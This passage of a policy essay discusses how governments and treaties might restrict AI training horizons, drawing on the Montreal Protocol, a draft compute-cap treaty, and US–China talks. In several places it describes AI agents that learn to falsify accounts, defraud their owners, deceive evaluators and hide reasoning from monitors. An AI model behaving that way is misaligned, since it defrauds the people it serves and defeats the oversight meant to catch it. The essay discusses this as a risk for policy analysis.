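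Sacks's long tail is a serious problem for a training restriction. A retailer could download a small model and train it on its own sales records, rewarding it for the year's profit. The training might cost very little, so any threshold high enough to spare start-ups would also exempt the retailer. Yet the retailer's agent could learn to falsify accounts as readily as a frontier developer's. A law might reasonably accept this gap because a small model can do less damage. It could also put the duty on companies that sell training services, which are fewer and easier to inspect than their customers.

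According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei gives a regulator great power without explaining how to keep the regulator honest. His objection is strongest against a general power to block training, which officials could use to favour or punish a company. A narrow rule about graders or horizons would give officials less opportunity to do this, though a leading company could still influence how they write the rule.

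A useful test of a rule is which companies it burdens and whether that burden makes people any safer. The answer doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, and an honest company can propose a bad rule.

### The administration and the new Congress

President Trump rejected new rules in September. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*. Vice-President JD Vance said the companies' request for regulation felt like "a trojan horse". According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, he also told companies that thought they were building Frankenstein to stop, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry could regulate itself. Sacks told CBS News that the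 fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products, to official approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December. Under liability, no one has to define a horizon, and a developer whose shop agent defrauded its owner would have to consider the cost of the next fraud when choosing how to train. But people can sue only over harm they discover, so liability protects least against an agent that has learned to avoid discovery. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no company left to pay. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says compliance with the new law should not protect a company from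 being sued.

The administration does sometimes intervene. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute, and they want Congress to create an expert agency. Informal pressure can delay a release, but it would be a poor way to maintain a training restriction for years because developers would have no fixed rule to build their systems around.

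Congress may become more willing to act in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a united Democratic party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join it. Some Democrats want much more than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

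A weak federal law could be worse for training restrictions than none if it stopped states from going further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal in June to write three state measures, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and override the states' own rules. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, and one large state could test a narrow rule, such as keeping graders away from the chain of thought, before anyone tried to impose it nationally.

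## Agreements between states

A US federal law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not DeepSeek, and a Chinese law would do the reverse. A treaty could cover all three, but no court or police force can force a great power to comply. The economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty has to be **self-enforcing**, meaning that each member would rather keep it than leave, given what the other countries do.

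An invented example shows why a large agreement is hard to sustain. Suppose ten countries could each adopt the same training restriction. A country that adopts it loses 5 units of welfare, and every country, including that one, gains 2 from the added safety. If all ten adopt it, each ends up 15 better off, but any one of them could leave, regain 5 and lose only 2. Suppose also that members keep the restriction only while it benefits them as a group. A treaty among three then holds, because each member gains 6 − 5 = 1, and if one left, the other two would drop the restriction as well. A treaty among four does not hold, because a member gains 3 by staying but would gain 6 by leaving while the other three kept the restriction. The ten countries together gain 45 from a treaty of three, compared with 150 from a treaty of ten. Barrett's models often have the result that many countries join mainly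 when cooperation would achieve little.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this problem partly by restricting trade. Members stopped buying the chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from non-members, and later stopped buying refrigerators and other products that contained them. Each country that joined shrank the market left to non-members.

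In the example, suppose that countries on opposite sides of the treaty stop some of their trade, which costs each country 1 for every country on the other side. When k of the other nine countries have joined, staying out costs a country k in lost trade. Joining costs it 9 − k in lost trade, plus the 3 that the restriction costs it on balance. It prefers to join if

k > (9 − k) + 3

which is true once more than six others have joined. A country that joined when only two others had would lose by it. But after seven have joined, the rest want to follow, and then nobody wants to leave. To spare countries from having to go first, the Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Rich countries later helped poorer ones pay for substitutes, and eventually every country joined.

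### Why AI training is a harder case

The trade measures worked partly because a customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator. The Protocol's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A shop agent is like those electronics, because a buyer can't tell by examining it whether it learned from a year's profit or from an overseer's approval.

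Governments could restrict trade in chips instead, since developers need them whatever their training method. The threat of losing access to chips weakens as countries learn to make their own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. A trade penalty also has to stop when a country complies, because if China expects to face chip controls whatever it does about training, the controls give it no reason to accept a training rule.

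The Montreal Protocol could start with some countries and attract the others, but an AI treaty would need both the United States and China almost from the start, because they lead the field and each worries most about the other. Breaking the Protocol gained a country only some cheap refrigerant, whereas secretly breaking an AI treaty might give it enough economic and military power to ignore the penalties.

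### A draft treaty with a cap on compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the treaty from day to day.

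The treaty limits the number of operations in a training run. The table also gives the time a run would take on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips.

| Operations in the run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and may use only approved methods | Up to 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | The same for a new model, but forbidden for post-training | Up to 2 years |
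| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for safe uses | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is slightly below what developers were using for models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any larger cluster into a facility declared to the technical body, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models. Members normally could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. This restriction is the draft's closest equivalent to the Montreal trade measures, since a country that joined could own and make chips under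 supervision.

### Why the draft also restricts research

A compute cap alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval on an unmonitored cluster. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply a slower decline, with the same drop taking about seven years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but to enforce them they would eventually have to monitor home computers.

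Progress also comes in jumps, with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

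These research restrictions would not limit which existing training methods developers use. A developer could still reward an agent for the results of long tasks, since that requires no new research. The restrictions might stop someone from inventing a better way to assign credit over a year, but they might equally stop someone from improving MONA if the improvement made general-purpose models much more capable.

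The list of approved methods is a better place for a training rule. The draft's definition of methods includes reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the technical body could approve one-step horizons and leave longer ones off the list. Before a run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to hand over all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. That is much more access than regulators have under any existing law. But the list is meant to expose forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues don't propose using it to restrict horizons. Either government could also veto a change to the list.

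### Enforcement

A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days, or ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only if the whole executive council agrees to the inspection. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty promises protection and asylum.

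Penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a data centre by cyberattack or destroy it in a military strike, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues believe governments that understood the danger would be willing to do this.

Such threats are better suited to deterring a secret attempt to build superintelligence than a breach of a training rule. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model without authorisation and in violation of the training limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If long horizons were off the approved list, a developer who changed the discount factor after inspectors approved a run could in principle expose its country to attack. However, the draft requires any military response to be necessary and proportionate, and no sensible government would attack a nuclear power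 over a change to a discount factor. If everyone knows this, the threat won't deter anyone. A training rule would need smaller penalties that other countries would be willing to impose, such as suspending approval for the offender's next run.

### When to lift the limits

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its limits once researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, governments can control misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to develop AI further. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. According to the commentary, barriers to leaving are difficult in practice, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

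In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) studied how to end such a treaty. He looked at earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that listed conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. He graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

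A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies could also spend the last year preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety research and society's readiness tracks the danger best, but governments would find it harder to judge. Finke also considers relaxing the limits if AI causes few incidents, and warns that someone could stage incidents to keep the treaty going. With a training rule, this condition could also relax the limits too early, because agents that had learned to hide their fraud would leave few recorded incidents.

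He recommends a five-year treaty that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period would give the other members time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty started building one.

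A developer that already has the data centre can lengthen its training horizons by changing its code, so a country that left a treaty limiting horizons could restart long-horizon training the same day. A notice period for withdrawal would help the country's rivals only if the country kept to the limit until the period ended and inspectors could confirm this.

Finke thinks a restriction might need no such conditions if it targeted the danger directly rather than a proxy like compute. A ban on hiding reasoning from monitors might come close to doing this, but a cap on training horizon doesn't, because nobody knows which horizons are dangerous. Governments would want a way to relax the cap if long-horizon training turned out to be safe.

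### Losing the chance to agree

A government that improves its tests first and restricts training only if they find something alarming might act too late, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies how easily they could recover from each. Some are reversible, such as AI companies gaining political influence or other states refusing inspections. Chips that have spread to hidden sites would be difficult to bring back under control. He thinks it would be almost impossible to undo the discovery of more efficient training methods or the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

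The last of these is hard to reverse because a model is much easier to copy and run than to train. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the weights of the largest open models would fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

Barnett also cites estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. At the top of that range, the gap between the draft treaty's upper and lower limits would last less than 14 months instead of four years.

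Barnett points out that a government needs largely the same means of monitoring chips to require certain safety techniques as to require a complete halt. An international cap on horizon would therefore be much harder to set up than its simplicity suggests. But governments that can't yet agree on which training is dangerous could start building the monitoring system now and decide later what to use it for. Since nobody knows when the point of no return will come, Barnett recommends acting early, while the burden is relatively small.

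### Making restraint believable

Two governments that both want a treaty may still doubt each other's future behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that is not convinced might attack out of fear before the United States has that capability. "Restraint" here concerns how AI is used, so the United States could demonstrate it without limiting how it trains models.

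A government can make a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would harm the government itself, which political scientists call tying hands. Suppose breaking a public promise would do a government 10 units of harm through lost trust. The promise is believable while the government would gain only 5 units by breaking it, but not if powerful AI raises the gain to 100. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem: a country's intentions can change with its leaders. For example, within a decade the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined it and given notice that it will leave again.

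Both problems affect promises about training. A country might sincerely accept a cap on horizon while neither side is ahead, then abandon it when a secret advance offers a decisive lead. A rival that expects this may refuse the cap. Patell and Guest suggest that actions that make a promise hard or impossible to break could be more convincing than words. The draft treaty's commentary mentions an example for compute limits, in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut down the other's chips. Such a switch would be a crude tool for a horizon cap, because it would also stop all permitted training on those chips.

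States may not need to trust each other completely to reach an agreement. A rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get one, needs less reassurance than a rival that is certain of both. Inspections might be enough to support a training rule if they made each side confident enough that the other was complying for restraint to be worthwhile.

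### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for building it. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, according to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

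The United States and China have attempted something much smaller. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November about the dialogue's purpose, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

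Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Neither the dialogue, as Bessent described it, nor the military agreement restricts how anyone trains a model. Exchanging test methods is a form of evaluator hardening, and both countries can benefit from it without trusting each other much. The incident channel could eventually support a training rule if the governments used it to report agents that had learned to deceive their evaluators. Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty developing from modest steps like these, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders and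 confidence-building measures.

Trump seems unlikely to take the later steps. On the day he met Xi, he told other Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. SI is his administration's term for AI. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

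China has its own reasons to distrust a treaty that Americans write. In July, Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this concern by giving China the same veto as the United States. But it gives most other countries little say, which fits badly with Xi's promises to help developing countries build up their own AI.

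### Models that anyone can retrain

Xi also supports open-source AI and has proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train it further. Poorer countries and small companies benefit, but the developer can no longer control how the model is trained.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, many of them open, that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. A treaty can't recall these models, so the draft lets people keep using them and forbids only large amounts of further training.

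That still allows a lot of long-horizon training. Suppose a retailer downloads an open model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. The 10²² operations that need no approval would cover about 42 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 attempts of a million tokens each. The real number would be lower, because very long texts need extra computation. But the retailer could still reward the model thousands of times for the profit it makes in a simulated year, without an inspector seeing the code.

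Governments could lower the threshold, but would then have to inspect far more businesses. They could instead restrict which models developers may release. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, so a model that was safe under a one-step horizon might still be too dangerous to release. A developer could check by training a copy on long tasks and testing it. This check would be most convincing if outside assessors chose the tasks. However, a rule that blocked releases would conflict with China's support for open models.

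Evaluator hardening doesn't hold up much better than a horizon cap after a model is released. The original developer may have used surprise stock counts and a second AI to catch fraud, but whoever trains the model next chooses a new evaluator, and the retailer might use only the December accounts.
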